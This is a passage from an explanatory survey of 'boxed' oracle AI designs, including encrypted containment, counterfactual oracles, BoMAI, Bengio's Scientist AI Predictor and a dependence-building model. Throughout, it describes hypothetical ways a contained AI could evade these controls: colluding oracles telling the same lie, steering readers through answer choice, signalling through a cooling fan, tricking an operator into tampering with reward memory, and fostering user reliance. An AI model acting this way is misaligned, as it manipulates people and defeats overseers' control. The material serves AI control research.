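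Christiano at first argued that no AI would do this, because it would be destroyed and would gain nothing from what later AIs did. Critics replied that the AIs could predict each other's decisions and cooperate without communicating, so some might accept destruction for a result they all wanted. Christiano later agreed there was a problem and added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all". The scheme depends on the same assumption as a reset, that no AI cares what happens to the others.

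Another suggestion was to have the AI also prove that its proof is the shortest. A program could check this second proof too, so people would never need to read it. Christiano doubted this would work for hard problems. He thought a hundred clever people might prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers, in a hundred years, but probably couldn't prove they had found the shortest proof. Another participant thought the second proof would probably be too long for anyone to check.

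An answer can be harmful even if the question fully determines it. Christiano gave the example of asking for the first substance on a list that passes a test for curing cancer. If almost every substance that passes would also wipe out humanity, the first one probably will too, even though the AI didn't choose it.

### Running the AI under encryption

All of these restrictions work only if the AI's output goes to the checking program and nowhere else. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Christiano proposed ensuring this with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Craig Gentry had recently shown that such encryption was possible if a certain mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice.

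The operators encrypt the AI and its data and run the whole computation in encrypted form. The AI's answer comes out encrypted, and the checking program tests it without decrypting it. The operators then decrypt one bit to learn whether the answer passed. They decrypt the answer itself only if it passed.

The computer's heat, radio waves and power consumption still depend on what it is doing, but it handles only encrypted numbers. Without the secret key, nobody can distinguish a run of the AI from a run of a harmless program of the same size. If the AI could send a readable signal through the fan, that signal could be used to break the encryption. So the method deals with all the physical channels, including any the designers haven't thought of.

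The key is a weak point. The operators need it to decrypt the result, and a computer that uses the key may leak part of it through the radio waves it emits. Christiano therefore recommended keeping the key well away from the AI, and suggested quantum computers for the most cautious. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) pursues that idea using encryption schemes that work only on quantum computers.

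*FHE can't save us* (2024) estimates that encryption also makes a computation 1,000 to 1,000,000 times slower, so an answer that normally takes an hour would take between six weeks and 114 years. The estimate is rough. In one of the post's examples, multiplying two encrypted numbers takes about nine seconds instead of a few nanoseconds, which suggests a much larger slowdown. According to the post, even under very optimistic assumptions about hardware progress, computation would still be 10 to 100 times slower. A commenter claims that splitting the computation among several parties instead, so that none of them sees the whole, would be faster by several orders of magnitude.

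Even if encryption required no extra computation, it would not change the AI's declared output. Christiano wrote that the method suits problems with a single correct answer that a program can verify, and that if several solutions would pass, the AI can influence people by choosing which one to give. The laboratory could run its AI under perfect encryption and still face the same danger from the gas after decrypting the number 19.

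### Comparing several oracles

The laboratory could put the same question to several AIs and act only if they agree. One contest entry proposed a strict version for mathematics. The designers train several AIs from different random starting points and choose at random how many to use. A program compares their outputs and deletes everything unless they all match. Because people see only the agreed answer, adding more AIs doesn't increase the number of bits they receive.

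As before, the method fails if the oracles all tell the same lie. Another participant objected that they might do so, because one lie might be more profitable than all the others. He thought honest oracles would probably agree more often than dishonest ones, but doubted that anyone could prove the difference would be large enough to measure.

The method can also reject honest answers when a question has several correct ones. If 1,000 proofs are valid and two honest oracles each pick one at random, their outputs will match only once in 1,000 attempts on average. Requiring an exact match therefore works best for questions with a single answer, like the prime factors of a number. But a program can check those factors by itself, so comparing oracles adds little protection against false answers.

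Comparing oracles is much more useful against an AI that withholds an answer. If four oracles say that they can't find a proof shorter than 500 digits and a fifth produces one with 480, the checking program will confirm the shorter proof, even though the other four are in the majority. One honest oracle is therefore enough, provided that it is capable of finding the answer. The same approach would help with Christiano's scheme, in which nobody could check a "no", but it would still fail if every oracle withheld the answer.

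No program can determine which oracle is right about the laboratory's own question. If one names compound 7 and another names compound 19, the chemists learn that at least one answer is wrong, or that the two compounds are about equally good.

### What is left to ask

The contest entries give some idea of what people could still ask under these restrictions. They fell into two groups, one for each of the designs that Armstrong considered safest. In the questions for a low-bandwidth oracle, people mostly use it to direct their attention. They list the possible answers, the oracle picks one, and they investigate it.

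In an entry called "Bug Finder", the oracle identifies the most serious error in a piece of software by giving its location in the code and choosing its type from a short list. Experts then examine that location, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious an error they find. For a program of 10,000 lines and four types of error, the answer carries about 15.3 bits. If the oracle names a line with nothing wrong, the experts waste the time they spend checking it.

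The laboratory could use the same idea. If a synthesis has 40 steps and the chemists list five kinds of hazard, they could ask which step is most dangerous and which of the five hazards it poses. The AI would have 200 possible answers, or about 7.6 bits, and the chemists would check the step themselves before starting. The AI could still point to a minor hazard in step 12 to draw attention away from the gas in step 30, so they would have to check the other steps as carefully as before.

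Two entries shared the $350 prize for the best low-bandwidth question. In one, by the forum user William_S, people have a plan for building a safe AI and list possible ways to look for problems with it. The oracle picks the most promising of these, and people judge its choice against a random one, as in the research-funding example. The oracle can waste their time or lead them away from a fatal flaw, but it can't write any of the criticism itself.

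The other winner, by Wei Dai, asks the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime that somebody is committing or planning. The oracle gives a location on Earth and a place to look, such as a basement or a browser history. Investigators search there, and search further only if they find enough evidence. The answer is short, but the Earth's surface contains about 5 trillion squares ten metres across, so the location alone carries about 42 bits, over eight times as much as naming a compound. The question is also about people, so an AI with its own aims could report a real criminal because he was in its way, and stay silent about a worse one.

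Wei Dai also submitted a question that he thought covered nearly all his other low-bandwidth ideas. People list several courses of action, the oracle picks the one with the best consequences, and they follow its advice. Later, judges reward the oracle according to how well things turned out.

This question is the most useful of the set and probably the most dangerous. cousin_it raised a worry much like Bob's in Yudkowsky's dialogue, that the oracle might steer people away from an action that would stop a hostile AI, because that AI could later give it the highest possible reward. This could happen even if the list were short and every action on it looked harmless to the people who wrote it. The oracle would have a motive to mislead them because its reward comes after they have acted on its answer, from whoever is in charge by then.

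## Can the AI be left with no reason to use a channel?

Shielding, short answers and approved questions all limit what a channel can carry. Another approach is to leave the channel open but set the AI's rewards so that it gains nothing by misusing the channel.

A crude way to leave the AI with no reason to use a channel is for the chemists to give it no reward and switch it off before they read its answer. It then has no reason to manipulate them, but it has no reason to answer well either. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle to give the AI a reason to be accurate without giving it a reason to manipulate people.

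### A reward for answers that nobody reads

Suppose the chemists ask for a forecast of compound 7's yield. Call the actual yield *F* and the oracle's forecast *o*. After the oracle answers, a random device determines whether anyone will see the forecast. Usually someone will, and in that case the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down before the chemists read the forecast.

Occasionally, say one time in 100, the device hides the forecast from everyone. This is the erasure event, *E*. A program stores the hidden forecast and waits for the chemists to make the compound without it. It then takes the yield from a source that the designers chose in advance and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The whole reward is

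*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *S* is a rule for scoring forecasts.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so an answer that persuaded the chemists to open the container would earn it nothing.

### Why an honest forecast earns the most

*S* has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the expected value of *F*. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a recipe for such rules. Take any smooth function *g* whose graph curves upwards everywhere, write *g*′ for its slope, and let

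*S*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*) × *g*′(*o*).

If the oracle's expected value for *F* is *m*, its average score for announcing *o* is *g*(*o*) + (*m* − *o*) × *g*′(*o*). This is the height, at *m*, of the straight line that touches the graph of *g* at *o*. Because the graph curves upwards, it lies above every such line except where they touch. The line's height at *m* is therefore greatest when it touches the graph there, so the best announcement is *o* = *m*.

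If *g*(*o*) = *o*², the score is *F*² − (*F* − *o*)². The oracle can't affect the first term during an erasure, so it scores highest by minimizing the squared error.

The oracle's average reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by its average score when one happens. Since nobody reads *o* in that case, *o* can't change *F*. The best output is therefore

*o* = 𝔼(*F* | *E*),

the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer.

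In the start-up example, this removes the reward for steering, which had favoured announcing 0% or 100%. In an erasure, the company has a 40% chance of success whatever the oracle wrote. Announcing 40% gives an average squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for 0% and 0.60 for 100%.

The design puts no limit on the length of an answer. The oracle can answer several questions at once, with a reward equal to the sum of its scores, so the chemists could ask for the yields of all 32 compounds. At one compound a month, scoring the full list after an erasure would take 32 months. But the chemists could pick one compound at random after the erasure, make it, and score only that forecast. The oracle couldn't predict which one they would pick, so it would still do best by forecasting all 32 honestly.

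### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network had one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input was a list of 26 numbers, with a 1 for the company in question and a 0 for each of the others.

When an erasure hid the forecast, the first company earned 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0 for the last. A public forecast raised the company's profit by the rule described earlier. The network learned only from the erased forecasts.

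The average squared error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but the error on public forecasts did not. Once the network has learned the undisturbed profits, each public forecast leads to a profit 30% higher than the forecast. For example, a forecast of 25 leads to a profit of 32.5. If people ask about all 26 companies equally often, the average squared error on public forecasts settles at about 19.

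Training an oracle on public forecasts would have pushed it toward self-fulfilling ones, such as 10.5 for the company that would have earned 6. The counterfactual oracle settled on 6, which confirms that the reward selects the intended forecast. The experiment provides little evidence about safety, because such a small network couldn't have manipulated anyone, and the judge was a simple calculation that it couldn't influence.

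### Where the design could fail

The judge has to be automatic, because a human judge would be a reader the oracle could try to persuade. A program can easily compare a forecast yield with a measured one, but it can't easily score a 200-word explanation. If the designers used a language model as the judge, the oracle would again have a reader to persuade, and persuading it could raise the oracle's score.

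The judge also needs something to measure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. The laboratory would likewise have to make a compound without the help it asked for.

The oracle must also have no other way to affect the outcome during an erasure. If it could send a signal through the cooling fan, and somebody who understood the signal could adjust the yield to match the forecast, the oracle would score better by sending it. So the counterfactual oracle's answer is safe to read only if the container closes the other channels.

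The oracle learns only from erasures, which are rare. At one question a month and one erasure in 100, the laboratory would wait more than eight years on average for each lesson. Erasing half of the answers would provide six lessons a year, but the chemists would lose half of the advice. They could speed up the learning by having the oracle practise on compounds whose yields are already on record, since its forecasts can't change those.

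Rare erasures also weaken the oracle's reason to be honest. With one erasure in 100, improving the score by 0.1 adds only 0.001 to the average reward, so even a slight motive of another kind could outweigh it. If the oracle could tell that people were going to read its answer, it would expect a reward of zero whatever it wrote, and so would have no reason either to manipulate them or to tell the truth. The random device should therefore choose after the oracle has answered.

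Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Suppose an erasure hides the first oracle's profit forecast for the company that would have earned 6 without a forecast, and the managers then publish a second oracle's forecast of 6. The company earns 7.8. If the first oracle had foreseen this, it would have forecast about 7.8 instead of the profit without a forecast.

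The problem gets worse if the managers always ask another identical oracle after an erasure. Each oracle then expects somebody to eventually publish a forecast identical to its own. The only forecast that would come true is 10.5, the self-fulfilling one that the design is meant to avoid.

### Does the answer describe the wrong world?

Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions in general. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise, "assuming nobody reads this", is false, and knew when they asked that it would be. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a different situation from the one the reader is in.

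For example, a counterfactual oracle would put the start-up founder's chance of success at 40%. Once she and her investors have read that estimate, her chance falls to about 31%, and the oracle's answer doesn't account for the drop.

The best reply is that people often need to know what would happen without a forecast to decide what to do. If a counterfactual oracle predicts a 30% chance that compound 19 will release poisonous gas, the chemists install an extractor and the risk falls to 1%. The 30% is then wrong as a prediction, but it was their reason for installing the extractor. The objection doesn't apply to questions about melting points and other facts that forecasts don't affect, because the answer is the same with or without a forecast.

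Heitzig's own proposal also depends on the counterfactual answer, which his oracle uses as the baseline for building its set. Occasional erasures would let the designers measure that baseline, so the two designs could work together. His objection remains strong for questions about how people will respond to the answer itself.

Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes systems that work out the best action in a model of an imaginary world, which the designers have deliberately made different from the real one, and then take that action in the real world. Holtman treats this mismatch as a source of safety, and uses the method to build an emergency stop button and a counterfactual oracle, among other things.

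### A sealed room with an operator inside

The counterfactual oracle earns rewards only when nobody reads its answers. In another design, a person reads and rewards the answers, but the AI's goal covers only the time before that person can act on the answers. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) calls this design Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. "Myopic" means that the AI tries to maximize only the reward for its current session, called an episode.

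The AI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The room has one door, and no information can leave while the door is closed. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer fills in a reward of 0 for every remaining step and ends the episode before the door opens. A time limit prevents an episode from lasting forever.

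The AI can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward it cares about. Taking control of the laboratory or a country would come too late to increase that reward. The AI still has a reason to influence events in the room, including the operator's opinion of its answer.

Cohen and colleagues say that the human operator is there to judge and reward work that no program can assess, such as a promising research plan, and not as a safety measure.

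The AI keeps a large collection of possible models of the world, updates their probabilities as it gains experience, and plans with the most probable one. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses its actions instead. These episodes become rarer as the AI has less to learn from them. Cohen and colleagues prove that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided that the collection included a true model of the world from the start.

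### Why a closed door isn't enough

The rewards are final when the door opens, but they exist as numbers in the computer's memory. The AI might consider whether it could trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changed those numbers. Its experience can't rule this out, because if nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the models "my reward is what the operator typed" and "my reward is what the memory ends up containing" fit its evidence equally well. An AI that planned with the second model would have a reason to influence the outside world.

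Cohen and colleagues address this problem by making the AI prefer models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory to make these predictions starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

A model can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and compute afterwards what happened there. The memory used for those later calculations isn't penalized. But a model in which the current reward depends on outside events has to track those events during the episode, which should take extra memory.

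In the theorem, a model is benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events caused by the AI's actions in that episode. As β approaches zero, the probability that the AI eventually plans only with benign models approaches one.

The theorem depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, the assumption that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than a perfectly accurate description of the world. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in a public ranking of game-playing and control programs. Among programs that performed above the median, those for larger environments used more memory. They present this as a sign that researchers can test the assumption, but this comparison is far from a test on models of a room and the world outside.

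The assumption is also fairly new. According to an editor's note on the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the safety argument originally relied on two other assumptions, which were no longer needed after the researchers redesigned the AI's starting beliefs before the 2020 publication.

The theorem is seriously limited because it doesn't say how many episodes must pass before the AI becomes safe, and one bad episode could be enough for a disaster. A stronger penalty on memory might also prolong the dangerous period, because it favours models that are too small to describe the room until evidence rules them out. A follow-up paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers only informal arguments about what happens before the AI becomes safe. It also describes the design as impractical, since the AI would have to simulate the entire world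 along with many alternatives.

### What the operator can judge before leaving

Even if the theorem applies, the AI has an incentive to be convincing. Cohen and colleagues accept that its answers will be correct only insofar as the operator can recognise a correct answer. In the laboratory, the operator would have to score the recommendation of compound 19 before anyone had made the compound. The AI would have no motive to poison the chemists, or to mention the gas unless the operator was likely to notice the omission.

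Cohen and colleagues don't consider this kind of deception dangerous, because the AI isn't trying to gain power and the developers can adjust the system until it works. That is reasonable if the alternative is an AI that takes over the world. But the deception could still harm a chemist who doesn't find out about the gas before breathing it.

Longer episodes would help the operator judge the AI's answers. If the room contained a small laboratory, the operator could make the compound there and base the reward on the result. But the AI could then influence what happened in the laboratory, so the designers would have to make the room bigger and the work inside it safe.

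### A predictor with nothing to gain

All the designs above start with an AI that pursues rewards and try to point that pursuit in a harmless direction. The Scientist AI that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 is meant never to develop such aims. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed safety argument for the Scientist AI's central part, the Predictor.

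They worry about two features of current training. Language models learn to imitate people, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for answers that human evaluators like, which favours answers that influence the evaluators.

The Predictor takes a statement and some context, and estimates the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities you get by starting with broad initial beliefs and updating them on a fixed set of data. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for questions this broad, so the Predictor approximates it.

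### Separating what people say from what is true

An ordinary language model trained on a thousand claims that compound 19 is safe learns to repeat them. Before training the Predictor, its developers would label every record in the data as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records only that a certain source made a claim at a certain time. "A supplier's 2019 catalogue said that compound 19 is safe to heat" can be true even if heating the compound releases gas. The developers would label anything that isn't clearly a factual observation as a communication act.

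The Predictor then has to explain why people made these claims. Another component, the Explainer, suggests unobserved facts that would account for a record. For the catalogue, it must include the possibility that compound 19 really is safe to heat. It might also suggest that the supplier copied an old error or wanted to sell its stock. The Predictor estimates how likely each explanation is and learns from how well the explanations fit the rest of the data.

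The chemists can therefore ask "Is compound 19 safe to heat?" and get an estimate of the truth instead of a prediction of what a chemist would write. The same separation should stop the Predictor from adopting goals described in its data. If the data contain a story about a robot that resists being turned off, the Predictor's task is to explain why somebody wrote it, not to continue it in character.

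Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, facts will usually explain the records better than claims alone, because one fact can explain claims made by many people in many places. They think developers would have to test this assumption. It seems most plausible in chemistry, where measurements are plentiful, and less so in fields where nearly all the data are people's opinions.

### What consequence-invariant training forbids

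Training is consequence-invariant if the effects of a Predictor's deployed answers never influence which Predictor the developers end up with. This condition applies to the training objective, how training updates the model, and the choice among saved versions.

This rules out some practices that look harmless. Suppose the laboratory tries two versions of the Predictor for a year and keeps the one whose forecasts came true more often. The chemists' effort depends on the forecast, so the version that makes extreme forecasts has the better record. The laboratory selects for steering when it keeps that version, even though it only wanted accuracy.

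The Predictor may still predict the effects of its own answers. It treats an announcement as an intervention, so it predicts what would happen if somebody set the announced number to 90%, without taking that number as evidence about the compound. Developers may also add the results to the data for a later version. Repeated retraining could then bring back the problem of self-fulfilling models, unless the later version learns that the chemists succeeded because they had heard "90%".

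Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. They consider swapping future outcomes that the initial beliefs treat as equally likely, while leaving the past unchanged, and require training to treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart the same way.

They illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. The probability that it moves right is whatever the Predictor announces, provided that is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is accurate. A Predictor steering the marker towards +10 would announce 75% whenever the marker was left of +10, including at +5 and −5. But left and right are equally likely at the start, so a consequence-invariant Predictor has to give mirror-image answers at mirror-image positions. If it announces 75% at +5, it must announce 25% at −5, so it can't steer towards +10 from both.

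The protection has gaps. A Predictor could steer the marker towards 0 by announcing 25% at +5 and 75% at −5, which satisfies the mirror rule. The rule also gives no protection where an outcome has no equally likely counterpart. Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry only of the training process, because a real Predictor will make lopsided errors along the way.

### How likely is training to produce a dangerous Predictor?

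Mattsson, Berker and colleagues asked why a system as capable as the Scientist AI wouldn't interfere with its containment. Bengio and colleagues answer that this would take many coordinated errors, and that nothing in training would favor them.

In this design, the Predictor also serves as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of some harm the designers have specified. If the estimated increase reaches a set threshold, the software withholds the answer. A Predictor is dangerous if using it raises the odds of the harm by more than an agreed amount even with this guardrail. A dangerous Predictor must therefore underestimate harm when it serves as the guardrail.

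The argument groups Predictors into bands according to their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. Within each band, some fraction of randomly initialised Predictors would be dangerous. Let *R* be the largest such fraction in any band, and let *C* be the most by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

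probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

The proof starts from the fact that, within any band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most *C* times its starting value, and so at most *C* × *R*. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

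The hard part is showing that *R* and *C* are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute either directly. They expect *C* to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. However, training could still favour them by accident.

They explain why *R* should be small with the example of a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that seriously harming 100 users would require 100 wrong safety judgments about each of them. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors.

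The paper presents this figure as an illustration and points out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small only because it does assume independence. A neural network uses the same weights for every question, so a single misconception, such as that a certain style of flattery is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in a million has that misconception, *R* is at least about one in a million, however many separate errors the harm requires.

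The argument also leaves out harms that a single mistake can cause. If the Predictor wrongly judges that the chemists can safely make compound 19 without an extractor, that one error is enough to poison them. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and their theorem covers only harm that requires many coordinated errors or very large ones.

### What the argument leaves open

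The bound compares a trained Predictor with the Bayesian posterior, but the posterior could itself be unsafe. If the data contain no sign that compound 19 gives off gas, even a perfect Predictor will miss the danger. Many releases that each carry an acceptable risk could also add up to an unacceptable one. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that the system would be safe if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly.

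Somebody also has to define the harm. The paper says that a definition that could withstand a determined optimizer would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human values. It considers a rougher definition good enough here, because the definition only affects the guardrail and the analysis, and the Predictor isn't trained to pursue it as a goal.

A Predictor's internal calculations might also contain information, such as a hidden goal, that never appears in the Explainer's statements. Reviewers can read those statements, and the training objective penalises explanations that don't support their conclusions, but Bengio and colleagues say that their design solves this problem only in part. They argue that a hidden goal would still need a pattern of coordinated errors to cause serious harm.

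The safety argument doesn't cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, several Predictors that interact, or an AI agent built around one. The last exclusion matters because the software around the Predictor may pursue goals even if the Predictor doesn't.

That software also has to choose when several forecasts would each come true. Bengio and colleagues require it to follow explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. Heitzig suggests using his smallest set instead, which would remove the choice, though he notes that his method produces a set while their software releases a single answer.

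The July 2026 version of the paper describes requirements for a system but reports no trained Predictor. The rest of the design depends on separating claims from facts, and the paper has no finished method for doing so. The developers would also have to train the Predictor from scratch, because an existing language model may already have learned to imitate human goals. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper first step, which is to fine-tune an existing model on labelled data and check whether it becomes safer and more accurate.

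They also propose testing the bound by training many Predictors, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would refute the claim that *R* is small. A search that found none still couldn't certify the design, because it could miss a dangerous Predictor that behaves well on every question the researchers thought to ask.

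## Can an oracle be both useful and fully sealed?

Every design discussed so far leaves the AI at least one output that somebody reads. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that any useful design must do this. He was writing about the singularity, a hypothetical runaway process in which AIs design ever more capable AIs. He suggested creating these AIs inside a simulated world and watching them from outside. In the ideal version, a leakproof singularity, nothing inside the simulation could affect anything outside it.

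Chalmers concluded that a leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI can be useful or interesting to people only if it affects them in some way, and at the very least they have to observe it. Once they do, information has left the simulation and begun to affect them.

He didn't think that refusing to talk to the AI would solve the problem, because an AI with access to human texts could model its observers and behave in whatever way would make them release it. He therefore also wanted to keep information from leaking in, and warned that even quirks in the simulation's design could reveal something about its makers. He still recommended simulated worlds for early AIs because he thought they were almost certainly safer than giving the AIs bodies.

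Sealing off the AI's inputs also makes it less useful. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* points out that a machine with no information about the real world can't help with any real problem. For example, the laboratory's AI couldn't rank 32 compounds without information about them.

### Why a useful answer has to influence someone

To state the argument more exactly for the laboratory's question, let *o* be the number on the screen and *d*(*o*) be what the chemists do after reading it.

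If *d*(*o*) is the same for all 32 numbers, the chemists will do the same thing whatever the AI answers, so they could replace it with a blank screen and lose nothing. But if any two values differ, say *d*(7) and *d*(19), the AI can choose which of those two things the chemists do by choosing which number to show.

A useful answer can influence people even when it confirms what they already planned to do. If the chemists were planning to make compound 7 and the AI names it, they go ahead with more confidence, but they would have reconsidered if it had named compound 19. If no answer could have changed their plan, they had no reason to ask.

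The chemists can reduce this influence by checking answers before acting on them. If they test each recommendation for a week and drop any that fails, the AI can't get them to make a compound that fails the test. It can still choose among the compounds that pass, and its recommendations still determine what they spend each week testing.

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) proposes *IKC* + *KC* + *C* as a rough formula for an AI's impact on the world. *I* is intelligence, *K* is knowledge and *C* is control, meaning the actions the AI can take and is allowed to take. Every term contains *C*, so an AI that can neither act nor communicate has almost no impact, however intelligent it is. Impact here includes both good and bad effects, so reducing *C* to zero removes both.

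### One list limits both the benefit and the harm

Let *V*(*a*) be the value of an action *a* to the chemists, and let *a*₀ be what they would do without the AI. Let *L* be the set of actions that its answers can lead to. The most the AI can add is

max *V*(*a*) − *V*(*a*₀),

and the most it can cost them is

*V*(*a*₀) − min *V*(*a*),

where the maximum and minimum cover every action in *L*. Adding an action to *L* can raise either limit but never lower it.

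This example uses invented values, in thousands of dollars. Compound 7 is worth 100, and compounds 3 and 12 are worth 60 each. Compound 19, which gives off the poisonous gas, is worth −400. The other 28 are worth between 0 and 20. They include compound 1, worth 10, which the chemists would make if they had no AI.

The last column of the table covers the case where the AI names either the best compound on the list or the worst. It gives the probability of naming the worst at which asking the AI stops being worthwhile on average.

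| Compounds the AI may name | Most it can add | Most it can cost | Break-even chance of the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 90 | 410 | 18% |
| All except 19 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| All except 7 and 19 | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Only compound 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Removing compound 19 reduces the possible loss from 410 to 10 without reducing the benefit. But reviewers may not be able to single out compound 19. If compounds 7 and 19 both contain a chemical group that sometimes releases gas, cautious reviewers might reject both, and the laboratory would lose its best candidate. If reviewers allow only the compound the laboratory would have made anyway, the AI can cause no harm but also provides no benefit.

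So a useful list always leaves the AI some influence, but the chemists can still rule out serious harm, because they need to know less to remove a dangerous compound than to find the best one. If they would accept every option on the list, the result will be acceptable whatever the AI wants and however intelligent it is.

That guarantee depends on the reviewers' estimates of *V*. Compound 12 might pass every safety test and then, ten years later, break down in groundwater into something toxic. If the AI can foresee this and the reviewers can't, the reviewers will think they are in the second row of the table when they are in the first. They can reduce the danger by allowing only actions they could undo, such as making ten grams of a compound instead of selling ten tonnes, but they would then gain less from a good answer.

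### When people come to rely on the answers

The calculation also treats *d* as fixed, but people change how they respond to an adviser. After a year of good answers, the chemists might stop reviewing the list, or let the AI propose compounds of its own.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this change. In each round, the person does what the AI advises with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. If ε is 0, the AI is a perfectly boxed oracle. If ε is 1, it acts directly through the person. The AI's own messages change ε from one round to the next:

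ε<sub>next</sub> = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how much a message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades.

The AI in the model earns approval for each message. It can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that makes the person depend on it more. People who already rely on it rate its answers more highly, so the second kind of message earns less approval now but can lead to more later.

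In Oberman's numerical example, the AI loses 0.1 units of approval each time it sends a message that builds dependence. The first such message raises ε, the share of the AI's advice that the person follows, from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. The AI values each round 5% less than the one before. Over a session of 15 rounds, the first message gains the AI about 0.097 units, less than it lost by sending it. Over 16 rounds the gain is about 0.102, so the AI starts building dependence. If the relationship never ended and reliance never faded, the AI would send 64 of these messages, until the person followed about 47% of its advice.

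A safety check at the start wouldn't prevent this. Suppose the rule is that no message may shift the person's behaviour by more than the current ε. Since ε is by definition the share of behaviour that follows the advice, every message would pass, even as the messages raise ε.

One of the two remedies Oberman examines is to cap ε from outside. For example, the chemists could draw lots each month and follow the AI only when a particular ticket came up. Under the example's 5% discount, the person's total value over all future rounds is at most 20 units, and Oberman's general bound on the loss is 400 times the cap. A 1% cap therefore limits the loss to 4 units, but a 5% cap guarantees nothing, because the bound is then the full 20 units. The bound is pessimistic, since the person in the example loses only the share ε of the total value. But with a 1% cap, the chemists would follow the oracle's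 advice only one month in 100, so it would hardly be worth having.

A cap also doesn't undo harm already done. If the AI keeps recommending the same irreversible mistake and the chemists follow 5% of its advice, there is about a 95% chance that they will make the mistake within 60 answers. They would do better to take that option off the list.

The other remedy is to reset the relationship often. Sessions of 15 rounds remove the incentive to build dependence in this example, but they don't protect someone who trusts the AI from the start. Rewards that end with each answer, like those of the low-bandwidth oracle, would remove the incentive altogether, because the AI would gain nothing from later approval.

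Oberman calls the equation for ε a caricature, and the paper has no data on how fast real people come to rely on an oracle. It also leaves out that people's goals may shift under the AI's influence and that their own skills may fade, which could matter just as much. If the chemists forget how to rank compounds, *V*(*a*₀) falls, and the AI seems to add more than it used to even if its answers are no better.

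### Can a program judge whether an AI is harmful?

A reviewed list of outputs also covers only the channel the AI is meant to use. If the AI can also send signals through its cooling fan, for example, it can act in ways no reviewer approved. Developers would like a proof that the AI has no such channel, or that it would do no harm if it had one.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that total containment is impossible in principle. They start from the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong either way.

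Alfonseca and colleagues then imagine a perfect judge of harm, a program called Harm. Given any program *R* and any data *D*, it correctly determines whether running *R* on *D* would harm people. A controller blocks the run if it would and allows it if it wouldn't. They show that Harm can't exist:

1. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* stops, carries out an action that harms people.
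2. Running *T* harms nobody, because it is cut off from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if *T* stops.
3. Give HaltHarm to the judge. Its verdict reveals whether *T* stops.
4. This would work for every *T* and *I*, so the judge would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

The argument applies to a superintelligence under three assumptions: it can run any program a computer can run, the state of the world can supply any input, and at least one of the superintelligence's possible actions harms people.

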